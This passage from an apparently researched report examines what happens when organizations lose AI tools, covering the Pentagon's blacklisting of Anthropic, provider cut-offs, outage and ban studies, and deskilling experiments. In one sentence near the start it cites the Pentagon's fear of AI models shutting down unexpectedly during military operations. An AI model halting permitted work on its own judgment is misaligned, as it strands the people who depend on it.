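The second designation rested on a 2018 law about security in federal purchasing. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The Pentagon was thus defending its decision to stop using Claude partly by arguing that a supplier might one day cut off access. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

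Civilian agencies kept buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it. In September Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to its government service (FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026)). On October 27 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed with Anthropic on a 40% discount for federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

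In March, nobody could have known whether it was better to remove Claude quickly or wait for a settlement. The same order, announced on the same day, proved temporary for civilian agencies but lasting for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies that hurried to remove Claude did unnecessary work, while those in the Pentagon who waited had less time for a migration they had to complete anyway.

### When the AI company cuts off the customer

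Customers have usually had less time when the provider made the decision. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, the maker of a popular coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote that the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to keep paying. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

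Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that hosted the same Claude models, but not enough for all its users. It gave priority to paying customers, removed Claude for free users unless they supplied their own Anthropic account, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the takeover by OpenAI fell through, another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. The product had stayed online during the six weeks without full access, with a worse selection of models. Users could move to a competing tool that still had Claude, so Windsurf risked losing customers even though its software worked.

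A year earlier, in June 2024, OpenAI had given developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their API traffic from July 9. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but many developers there had reached the API anyway. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and other Chinese companies were offering free use of their own models and help with moving. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through Azure, so the block hit small developers harder than large companies that could get an Azure contract. Chinese models were further behind in 2024 than they are now, and the free offers show that substitutes existed but not how well the developers' products worked afterwards.

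In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries such as China, wherever it operated. The rule took effect immediately, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group could lose Claude without changing anything about its business. Zhipu again offered affected customers a way to switch. About two months later ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dropped Claude from the international version of its coding tool Trae but kept models from other developers, including OpenAI and Google. Trae's users could still switch to another model, much as StateChat's could.

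### Two companies that lost their cloud services

Two older cases involving ordinary office and cloud software show what can happen when an organization loses its records as well as a tool.

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The European Union sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. On July 22, Microsoft cut off its services, although Nayara had paid for them and neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Employees lost their email and Teams accounts, and the company lost access to its data on Microsoft's systems. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services by July 30. The refinery kept running throughout, though it reduced output that summer. The sanctions had also driven away ships and buyers, so we cannot attribute the reduction to the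 loss of software.

The United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank and its Russian owner, Alfa-Bank, on April 6, 2022. According to Dutch press accounts, American technology companies, including Microsoft, then stopped serving Amsterdam Trade Bank, and its staff lost their email. Other banks and suppliers stopped dealing with it too. A Dutch court declared it bankrupt on April 22, although it reportedly had enough money to pay its debts. The loss of its computer systems was one of several causes, and the bank might have failed even if it had kept them, because it could no longer make payments.

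### Why some recovered and others did not

How well customers coped depended more on how many suppliers the prohibition covered than on how important the lost service was. The February order barred agencies from using one supplier, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were eager to replace it. The sanctions against Amsterdam Trade Bank barred almost every supplier from serving it, so a second provider under the same law would not have helped. Nayara's case fell between these two, because European sanctions did not bind Rediff and Nayara could turn to it for email.

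Among organizations that were free to change providers, those already using a second one moved fastest. The State Department was already using one, but the Pentagon had none on its classified networks and needed about seven months to move, with the old model still running. If Anthropic had switched Claude off on February 27, Maven's users would have had no model for at least several weeks, and perhaps several months. No case in this group shows how that would have affected their work.

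The cloud cut-offs were worse because they also blocked access to data. An agency that stops using Claude normally keeps the documents it sent to the model, whereas Nayara could not open its own files. This difference may be shrinking, because customers increasingly build agents, store instructions and keep records of past work on an AI provider's systems. The Pentagon's developers were already worried about losing their agents in March. These customers have to recover their work from the old provider before moving to a new one, and a sudden cut-off could leave them no time to do so.

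## What bans and outages did to people's output

Most organizations that lost Claude in 2026 described the change in interviews but did not measure how much their output fell. Economists have measured such losses elsewhere by treating Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and outages at AI companies as natural experiments. Few such studies exist. Of the 14 studies of programmers' productivity in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), only two were natural experiments.

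### How a ban or an outage reveals the effect of a model

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be misleading, because the most eager or skilled workers may adopt it first. A ban or an outage reduces this problem because it takes the tool from everyone at once, on a date they didn't choose.

Researchers also compare the affected group with one that kept the tool, because output can change for other reasons. Italian programmers, for example, might have written less code in April 2023 because of Easter. Suppose they made 100 changes to their code per week before the ban and 90 during it, while French programmers, who kept access, went from 100 to 95. Researchers would infer that the Italians would have dropped to 95 anyway, and attribute only the other five to the ban. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same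 amount without the ban. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups' output moved together in earlier weeks.

Researchers compare the hours or days of an outage with similar periods when the service was working. They can't use an unaffected country for comparison because an outage usually affects users everywhere.

The main problem with both methods is that people switch tools. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, counts as cut off but lost almost nothing. The same is true of someone who never used ChatGPT. If a third of programmers used it and the whole group's output fell by 5%, the users' output must have fallen by about 15%. Because the published figures average over everyone, they usually understate what a dependent user lost. They also measure the loss after people have found whatever substitutes they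 could.

### Trading programs during outages in 2025 and 2026

The most recent evidence comes from Ethereum, a public ledger on which anyone can trade digital assets and run programs. Some operators write programs to make small, quick profits, for example by buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. The ledger records when an operator releases a new program and every trade the program makes. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, used these records to study what happened when AI services failed.

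The data run from January 2025 to October 2026, so the tools include recent coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Wu compiled a registry of AI outages and selected disruptions of one to 24 hours in the services that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers. For each day, Wu counted how many of the roughly 9,000 addresses (accounts on the ledger) belonging to such operators released a new trading program.

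The statistical model relates each day's count to the hours of disruption that day and on each of the previous three days. It allows for differences between weekdays and months. Each hour of disruption multiplies the expected count by a fixed factor, which is about 0.95 for disruption on the same day. Eight such hours multiply the expected count by 0.67. The table shows the estimates for an eight-hour disruption followed by three normal days.

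| Day | Addresses releasing a new program, relative to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

If 100 addresses normally released a program each day, these ratios would mean that 67, 82, 66 and 123 did so over the four days, for a total of 338 instead of 400. That is a fall of about 15%, with an interval from almost zero to 31%.

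Wu explains the pattern by the stages of writing software. An outage during final testing delays a release planned for that day, while an outage during earlier work delays one planned for a day or two later. The delayed programs then come out together on the third day. This is plausible, but the interval for the rebound includes 1, so chance could explain the difference from a normal day. The model also stops after three days, so a program that came out a week late would look the same as one that its author abandoned.

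The figure of 0.67 is less reliable than it looks. Disruptions in the registry lasted less than four hours on average, so the estimate for eight hours assumes that each extra hour does the same proportional harm. The operators together also released fewer than four such programs a day, so the daily counts are small and noisy.

Several checks nevertheless support the result. The same operators also put many programs on the ledger that do not trade, and the number of addresses releasing programs of any kind hardly changed on outage days, so the operators had not simply stopped working. Allowing for simultaneous outages at cloud companies made no difference. Four other ways of identifying the operators gave ratios between 0.62 and 0.73. The effect was weaker on Base, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum, where the number of operators releasing a trading program fell to 0.88 times its normal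 level two days after an eight-hour disruption.

Programs that were already running kept trading. During outages, trades that exploit price differences ran at 0.99 of their normal rate on Ethereum and 1.00 on Base. The programs do not query a hosted language model before each trade, because a request takes several seconds. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds and Base every two, and a program must decide within milliseconds to win a trade.

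One type of trade, liquidation, did fall during outages, to between a fifth and a half of its usual rate, depending on the comparison. In a liquidation, a program repays part of a borrower's debt and takes the collateral at a discount. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and in one comparison they were already low before the outages began. Wu therefore doubts that the outages caused the fall, but leaves the question open.

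The operators seem to have needed AI to build their software but not to run it. This interpretation depends on having data on both trades and new programs for the same operators. An observer who saw only the trades might have concluded that the operators did not use AI, while one who saw only the new programs might have expected the market to slow down too.

An organization can use the same distinction to sort its own work. A company that used a model to write its payroll program can still pay its staff without the model, but will be slower to fix or change the program. The map program in the previous section would stop the same night, because it sends every intelligence report to a model.

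The ledger does not record which AI service each operator used or whether they switched during an outage. When OpenAI's services failed, operators could in principle have switched to Anthropic or Google, but they still released new trading programs at only 68% of the normal hourly rate. Many probably waited for service to return, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected a much longer outage.

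### Two answers from Italy's ChatGPT ban

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in the country until April 28. ChatGPT was four months old, and programmers mostly used it by typing a question and copying the answer. Unlike a 2026 coding agent, it could not carry out a long software task by itself.

Two teams studied how the ban affected programmers by examining records of public projects on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no systematic loss of output overall and a gain among less experienced users. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found an overall loss, which was largest among the least experienced users.

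| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four workdays before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main measure | Whether a user produced anything on a given day | Number of projects started, changes made and changes proposed per week |
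| Overall output | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | Up about 8% (newer half of accounts) | Down 15.2% (newest quarter of accounts) |

The weekly figures from Bonabi and colleagues do not support their main explanation for the disagreement, which is that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied too short a period. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software takes weeks to plan, write and test, so comparing four days with four days could miss most of the effect. But they estimate that output fell by 7.9% in the first week of the ban in their data, April 1 to 7, the largest fall of the four weeks. That week includes all four of the days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied after the ban began. If the loss was already there in the first week, a longer period cannot be the main reason why only one team found it.

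The overall results may conflict less than they seem to. Kreitmeir and Raschky's margin of error runs from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the share of days on which a user produced something. The other study's runs from a 2% fall to a 10% fall in the number of contributions. A true fall of 3% would fit both. The measures also differ, since a programmer who makes two changes in a day instead of three lowers the number of contributions but not the number of active days. This difference can explain only part of the conflict, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead.

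The results for beginners are harder to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is the half of users who had joined GitHub since 2017, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter. The first group therefore includes many people the second study would call intermediate. But the second study's intermediate users produced 5% less during the ban, a fall that was not statistically significant, so the different cut-offs do not explain why only Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise.

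Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT slowed beginners down. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner might build on a wrong answer that an experienced programmer might spot at once, and then spend hours looking for the fault. In support of this, project owners accepted more of the beginners' proposed changes during the ban, a result that held after a correction for testing many outcomes. The evidence that beginners also produced more was weaker after the correction. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) places these findings alongside experiments in which AI did not help junior programmers.

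The gain may have other explanations. It peaked two days after the work week began and then shrank, and Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Some of the less experienced users may also have produced more because they worked longer. An appendix to the paper shows their working time on GitHub rising by about 16%, though working time and output would tend to rise together because both are measured from the same activity records.

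For a loss that lasts a month, the study by Bonabi and colleagues is the better guide, because it covers the whole ban and more people. The overall effect it found was modest. Italian programmers averaged about six contributions a week, so a 6.4% fall meant roughly two fewer contributions each over the four weeks. Neither study provides much evidence about beginners who now work with coding agents, because a tool that was wrong half the time could have slowed beginners down in 2023, while a reliable one would not.

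### Did Italians switch to something else?

The two teams also disagree about which substitutes Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that both arrived after the ban had ended, Bard in the European Union in July 2023 and Claude in Europe in May 2024. Bonabi and colleagues' account is better documented on this point.

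GitHub's Copilot, which then completed lines of code as a programmer typed, remained available. To see whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. The researchers treat the two figures as similar and conclude that few people switched. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but some switching would also make output fall less in the first group.

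Their check on VPNs is less convincing. They looked at the first week alone, assuming few people would have set up a VPN by then, and got much the same result as for the full month. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians' searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban and returned to normal over the next three. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, was about 9% higher than expected that week. Many of the Italians who wanted to get around the ban had apparently started looking within days. If so, some people evaded the ban in the first week, and both studies probably understate what programmers would have lost under a ban they could not escape.

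### Sharing knowledge and trying new languages

Bonabi and colleagues also measured knowledge sharing by counting how often programmers reviewed each other's code, reported problems and joined discussions. The total did not change significantly during the ban. After ChatGPT returned, it rose to 9.6% above its pre-ban level, mostly because of moderately experienced programmers.

The paper counts this as a benefit of having ChatGPT, which freed time for helping others. But programmers also had ChatGPT before the ban, so its return alone should have returned knowledge sharing only to its old level. They may have been catching up on reviews they had put off, although the figures show no clear drop during the ban. The increase was also small, at one extra action per person in about five months, compared with an average among Italian programmers of about one every two weeks.

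The third measure was how often programmers used a programming language that was new to them. This fell by 8.4% during the ban, a drop that was barely statistically significant by a lenient standard. It fell by 15.2% among intermediate users, with stronger evidence. The falls were largest for languages that are hard to learn or badly documented, such as those for operating systems and specialized devices. Beginners and the most experienced programmers showed no clear change.

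This measure captures learning that did not happen, not the loss of existing skills, which the experiments in the next section examine. A team that puts off learning a language for a month may hardly notice, but after a year it may have to turn down projects.

Financial analysts also seem to have done less during the ban. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies and so had the same news to work on. Software that detects AI-written text showed that the analysts in Italy used AI less, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. This design is stronger than comparing countries alone because the detection software gives some evidence that the affected analysts had been using the tool and stopped.

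An early draft of the same research, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reported that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in the least exposed. Share prices reflect what investors expect for years ahead, and investors in April 2023 did not know that the ban would end in four weeks, so this gap does not measure lost output.

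### Support agents who had learned from the tool

The most reassuring result comes from the oldest tool, an assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The assistant read their chats with customers and suggested replies. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average.

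The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could carry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before the company introduced the assistant, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. If agents had merely been copying its suggestions, chats during outages should have been as slow as they were before it was introduced.

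It would be odd if agents were faster without the assistant than with it. The estimate is noisy because outages were rare, and customers may have brought different problems during them. The pattern over time is more informative. Agents who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely kept their gains, while those who had often ignored them had no gains. This suggests that the agents had learned better ways to answer customers and could use them unaided.

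The agents were also well placed to cope because they were used to writing answers themselves. Even on a normal day, the assistant offered nothing in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents used only 38% of the suggestions they received. The invented retailer in the first section, whose assistant answers 800 of 1,000 messages without human help, would not have that practice. The study measured only how long chats lasted during outages, not whether agents solved the problem, and a chat can be short because the agent gave up.

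### Investors who traded less

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that US share trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the authors' university, reports eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and averaged about two hours.

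The size of the fall is uncertain. Chong's article, based on an interview with Lin, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume. Lee's article from the same university, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, is based on an interview with Cheng and puts it at roughly 6%.

Trading volume fell about half an hour after an outage began. It would have fallen at once if ChatGPT had been placing orders, so investors were more likely using it to read and summarize information, and ran out of fresh analysis after a while. In line with this, Cheng and colleagues found a larger fall for companies that had just released news and for those whose shares were mostly held by professional investors who trade often.

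Studies differ on which investors depended on ChatGPT most. Cheng and colleagues found the stronger effect among professionals. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), small investors' trades began to follow the signals an AI would draw from the news soon after ChatGPT came out, and stopped following them during outages. Both findings can be true, since the first study measured how much people traded and the second measured whether they bought or sold.

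Lower trading volume also doesn't necessarily mean lost output, since an investor who waits two hours before buying a share may lose nothing and may even avoid a mistake. There is some evidence that outages harm the market, because Cheng and colleagues found that well-informed investors traded less during them, and AI-assisted trading seemed to make share prices more accurate over the long run. Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's outage shutting down the market are unwarranted, because large institutions now use several tools. That argument is reasonable for an outage at OpenAI, but it would not apply to a pause that also stopped Claude and Gemini.

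### From hours and weeks to months

Multiplying the effect of a short loss of access doesn't give the effect of a long one. If each hour of disruption cut the release of new programs by about 5%, as in Wu's model, a full day would cut it to 30% of normal and a week to practically nothing. But the formula describes people who are waiting for a service to return, and long before a week had passed, operators would have moved to another model, written the code by hand or hired someone who could.

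Italy's ChatGPT ban lasted long enough for people to adapt, but the weekly estimates show no clear trend. Programmers' output was 7.9% lower than expected in the first week, 2.9% lower in the second, 0.7% lower in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth. The margins of error are wide enough that the loss could have been shrinking, growing or constant.

Some losses would take more than a month to appear. When the support agents lost the assistant for a few hours, they kept what they had learned from it, but a company that lost it for a year would hire new agents who had never used it and release new products for which nobody had learned good answers. The traders' programs ran normally through every outage, but Wu notes that operators must keep rewriting them as exchanges change. After several months without AI, more of the programs might be out of date, and the loss in software development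 would then affect trading too.

Other losses would shrink during a longer withdrawal as organizations adapted. Few would recruit or retrain people because of a four-week ban that could end any day, but over six months they could do both, or drop their least important work. These studies include no examples of organizations making such choices, because the tool came back first in every case.

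## Experiments that take AI away, and the loss of skills

If no other model is available, the organization needs enough people who know how to do the work themselves. Researchers have tested how well people manage by taking AI away from them. The results are easy to misread because people can do worse without AI for several reasons.

### Slower work, faded skills and unlearned skills

A hypothetical insurer illustrates the reasons. Before the company bought an AI assistant, an experienced employee settled 30 claims a day. With the assistant she settles 40, and on a day when it fails she settles 27, a drop of 13. Ten of those 13 are lost because she works more slowly without the tool, which would happen even if her own skill had not changed. The other three are lost because her skill has faded, since she used to settle 30 unaided. A colleague who joined after the assistant arrived settles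 only 15 without it, because he never learned to settle claims alone.

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) explains which comparisons can separate these effects. Testing people with and without the tool on the same day shows how much the tool contributes, but not whether anyone has lost a skill. To measure the effect on ability, researchers have to compare people who practiced with AI to people who practiced without it, and test both groups later without AI. A worse result for the AI group could mean only that the other group learned more, so showing that a skill has faded also requires a test from before people used AI.

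### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a study of ten heavy users of language models who were asked to stop using them for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and an English teacher. The researchers, from the South Korean university KAIST, based the study on the participants' 200 diary entries and later interviews.

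Participants put some tasks off and dropped others. Some accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who stopped perfecting the English in her emails to her professor. Participants often underestimated how long work would take without AI, and the English teacher had to adjust her schedule or work overtime. Several hesitated to ask other people for help because they feared being a burden, though two who asked found people more helpful than a model.

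Participants also saw benefits. They understood their work more clearly when they had to build the reasoning themselves, and felt the results were more their own. Having less time made some of them think harder about which tasks mattered.

Most of these difficulties involved slower work. Oh and colleagues interpret them as signs that people had organized their work around the tool, not that their skills had decayed. One undergraduate seems instead never to have learned the skill, since she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT. She would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, which suggests that people who most needed AI may have stayed away. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", but without an earlier test, nobody can tell whether he had lost that skill or never had it.

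The study did not measure output. The 200 entries also do not show how often people missed the tool, because the researchers required at least five entries per person per day. Participants knew they would get their models back within days, so they could postpone work with little consequence.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments that measured performance directly. The experiments involved 1,222 people in the United States and lasted about 13 to 15 minutes each. One group solved problems with help from GPT-5, while a control group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave both groups the same three final problems.

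The table shows the results for the 1,058 people in the analysis. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Task | People analyzed | Help for the control group | Final problems solved, AI group and control group | Final problems skipped, AI group and control group |
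|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | None | 57% and 74% (*d* = −0.45) | 20% and 11% (*d* = 0.27) |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | Worked examples, removed before the final problems | 71% and 77% (*d* = −0.20) | 10% and 7% (*d* = 0.10, not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | Reading tips, removed before the final problems | 76% and 89% (*d* = −0.42) | 8% and 1% (*d* = 0.42) |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and six of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everybody before the help began, and the gap between the groups was six percentage points, compared with 17 in the first.

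These experiments do not measure the loss of existing skills, because people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The control group had the advantage of recent practice, having just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, whereas many in the AI group had asked for the answers. One of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one.

Motivation probably mattered too. The AI group skipped more problems, although in the largest experiment the difference could be due to chance. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so people who had just been getting answers from the AI had little reason to work them out themselves. An employee with a customer waiting would have more reason to try. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they cannot tell whether the effect would last until the next day.

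People who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more diligent ones may have preferred hints. The few who never used it solved 89%, well above the control group, which also worked without AI, so differences between people must explain part of the pattern.

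Another randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm after the researchers removed the assistant, and less educated participants kept some of their gains. However, the final questions were about the task participants had just finished with AI, including their own explanation of the problem, so they could use what they had learned from the assistant. Together, the two results suggest that employees who suddenly lose AI may find it easier to continue a familiar case than to start a new one.

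### Learning a skill with AI

Missed practice matters more when the skill is new. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomized study of 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. In an older experiment, nearly 1,000 high-school students had a tutor built on GPT-4, a 2023 model. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but once they lost the tutor, they scored 17% lower on exams than students who had never had it. According to Trattner, a version that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm.

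Good results with AI can hide a lack of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied 124 people solving logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. Participants first worked alone. Then, for 20 minutes, two of the three groups could give up part of their score for help from a simulated AI, which revealed the correct position of one object at a time. Afterward, everyone worked alone again.

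Most people improved, but those who had used the AI placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final phase, compared with 3.86 for everyone else. When the researchers predicted each person's final performance from the middle phase, they overestimated the AI users by 0.22 objects per minute, or about 6%, and underestimated the others by 0.15.

The evidence that the AI caused the gap is weak, because people chose whether to use it. People randomly assigned access to cheap AI help improved by 1.32 objects per minute and those assigned no AI improved by 1.95, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is more useful as a warning that a manager who uses a team's output with AI to estimate what it could do alone will probably expect too much.

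AI does not always prevent learning. The customer-support agents described in the previous section, who still wrote most of their own replies, kept their gains during outages.

### Did experienced doctors lose a skill?

The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen, then used it only on some days. On days without it, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived. If using the software caused the whole difference, doctors missed adenomas in about six more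 patients per 100.

The study was observational, and the later group of patients was slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. But Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the groups probably remained. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

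That gap matters because the centers had become much busier. Poland had suspended its screening program, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived, up from 795 in the three months before. Doctors in a hurry might find fewer adenomas even if their skill had not changed. Detection was only 25.3% even on days with the software. A change in patients or workload could explain why both figures were below the earlier level, but so could a general loss of attention.

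Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that genuine skill loss is hard to reconcile with the study's other measures, which did not fall significantly. This is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per patient fell by about a fifth, as did the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the lower number per patient. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed almost the same.

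A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

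The trial cannot rule out a small loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after giving up the software. The experienced doctors had not found more polyps with it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps doctors become less attentive while they use the software regularly and recover after it is gone. If so, the first weeks of a withdrawal would be the most dangerous, but nobody has tested this directly. Three of the Polish study's authors later called it "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters from other doctors.

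### How often people need to practice

The most specific figures on skill loss come from medical training. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skill in emergency airway care and defibrillation declines four to six months after training. Keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months, and skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. According to *Surgery and technical skill decay*, people who had mastered an exercise on a robotic-surgery simulator became slower and less accurate after a six- or 12-week break. Most research of this kind covers novices and recent graduates, so experienced staff may keep their skills longer.

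A quick refresher may not be enough to maintain skills. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, people who kept practicing at home maintained or improved their skills. The group that was supposed to stop got worse, even though most of its members broke the rules and warmed up before the tests.

Aviation has long experience with the problem, because autopilots do much of the flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites advice from IATA, the airlines' trade association, to practice manual flying regularly. It also describes the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the crew had to take over from the automatic system after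 a sensor fault. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which pilots' manual skills remained largely intact, but their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose faults and decide what to do next declined. This is a bad sign for office work, which depends mostly on judgment. An employee may remember how to use the old claims software but no longer recognize a suspicious claim. Skill loss is not inevitable, however. Margondai and colleagues also cite reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

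An organization with no data of its own could reasonably start with a drill every three to six months, though this is a guess based on the medical figures. If results get worse from one drill to the next, the organization should practice more often. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European transplant society, also recommends periodic practice without AI.

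### What practice can and cannot recover

Suppose the insurer has ten experienced employees and ten newer ones, and each settles 40 claims a day with the assistant, for a total of 800. Without the assistant, the experienced employees settle 27 each and the newer ones 15, for a total of 420. The company would not see this difference between the two groups in its everyday figures.

Regular practice could restore the experienced employees to 30 claims each, which would add 30 a day. Training the newer employees to the same standard would add another 150, bringing the total to 600, but it would take much longer and has to happen before the assistant fails. The insurer would still be 200 claims short each day because people work more slowly without the assistant, and practice can't make up that difference. To settle those claims, it would need about seven more trained people. Otherwise it has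 to decide in advance which claims can wait.

At current skill levels, a one-day drill without AI for the whole office would delay 380 claims, so the insurer might test a few people at a time. It would also have to keep all 20 of its staff. If it used the assistant's extra capacity to cut them to 15, the office could settle only 450 claims a day without AI, even if everyone were fully trained.

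## Silent updates, safety rollbacks and retirements

When an insurer's AI assistant fails outright, employees know they have to settle claims by hand. They get no such warning when its answers silently get worse. If one answer in 20 goes from right to wrong, an insurer that settles 800 claims a day makes 40 more mistakes a day and may not notice for weeks.

### Why the same name can give different answers

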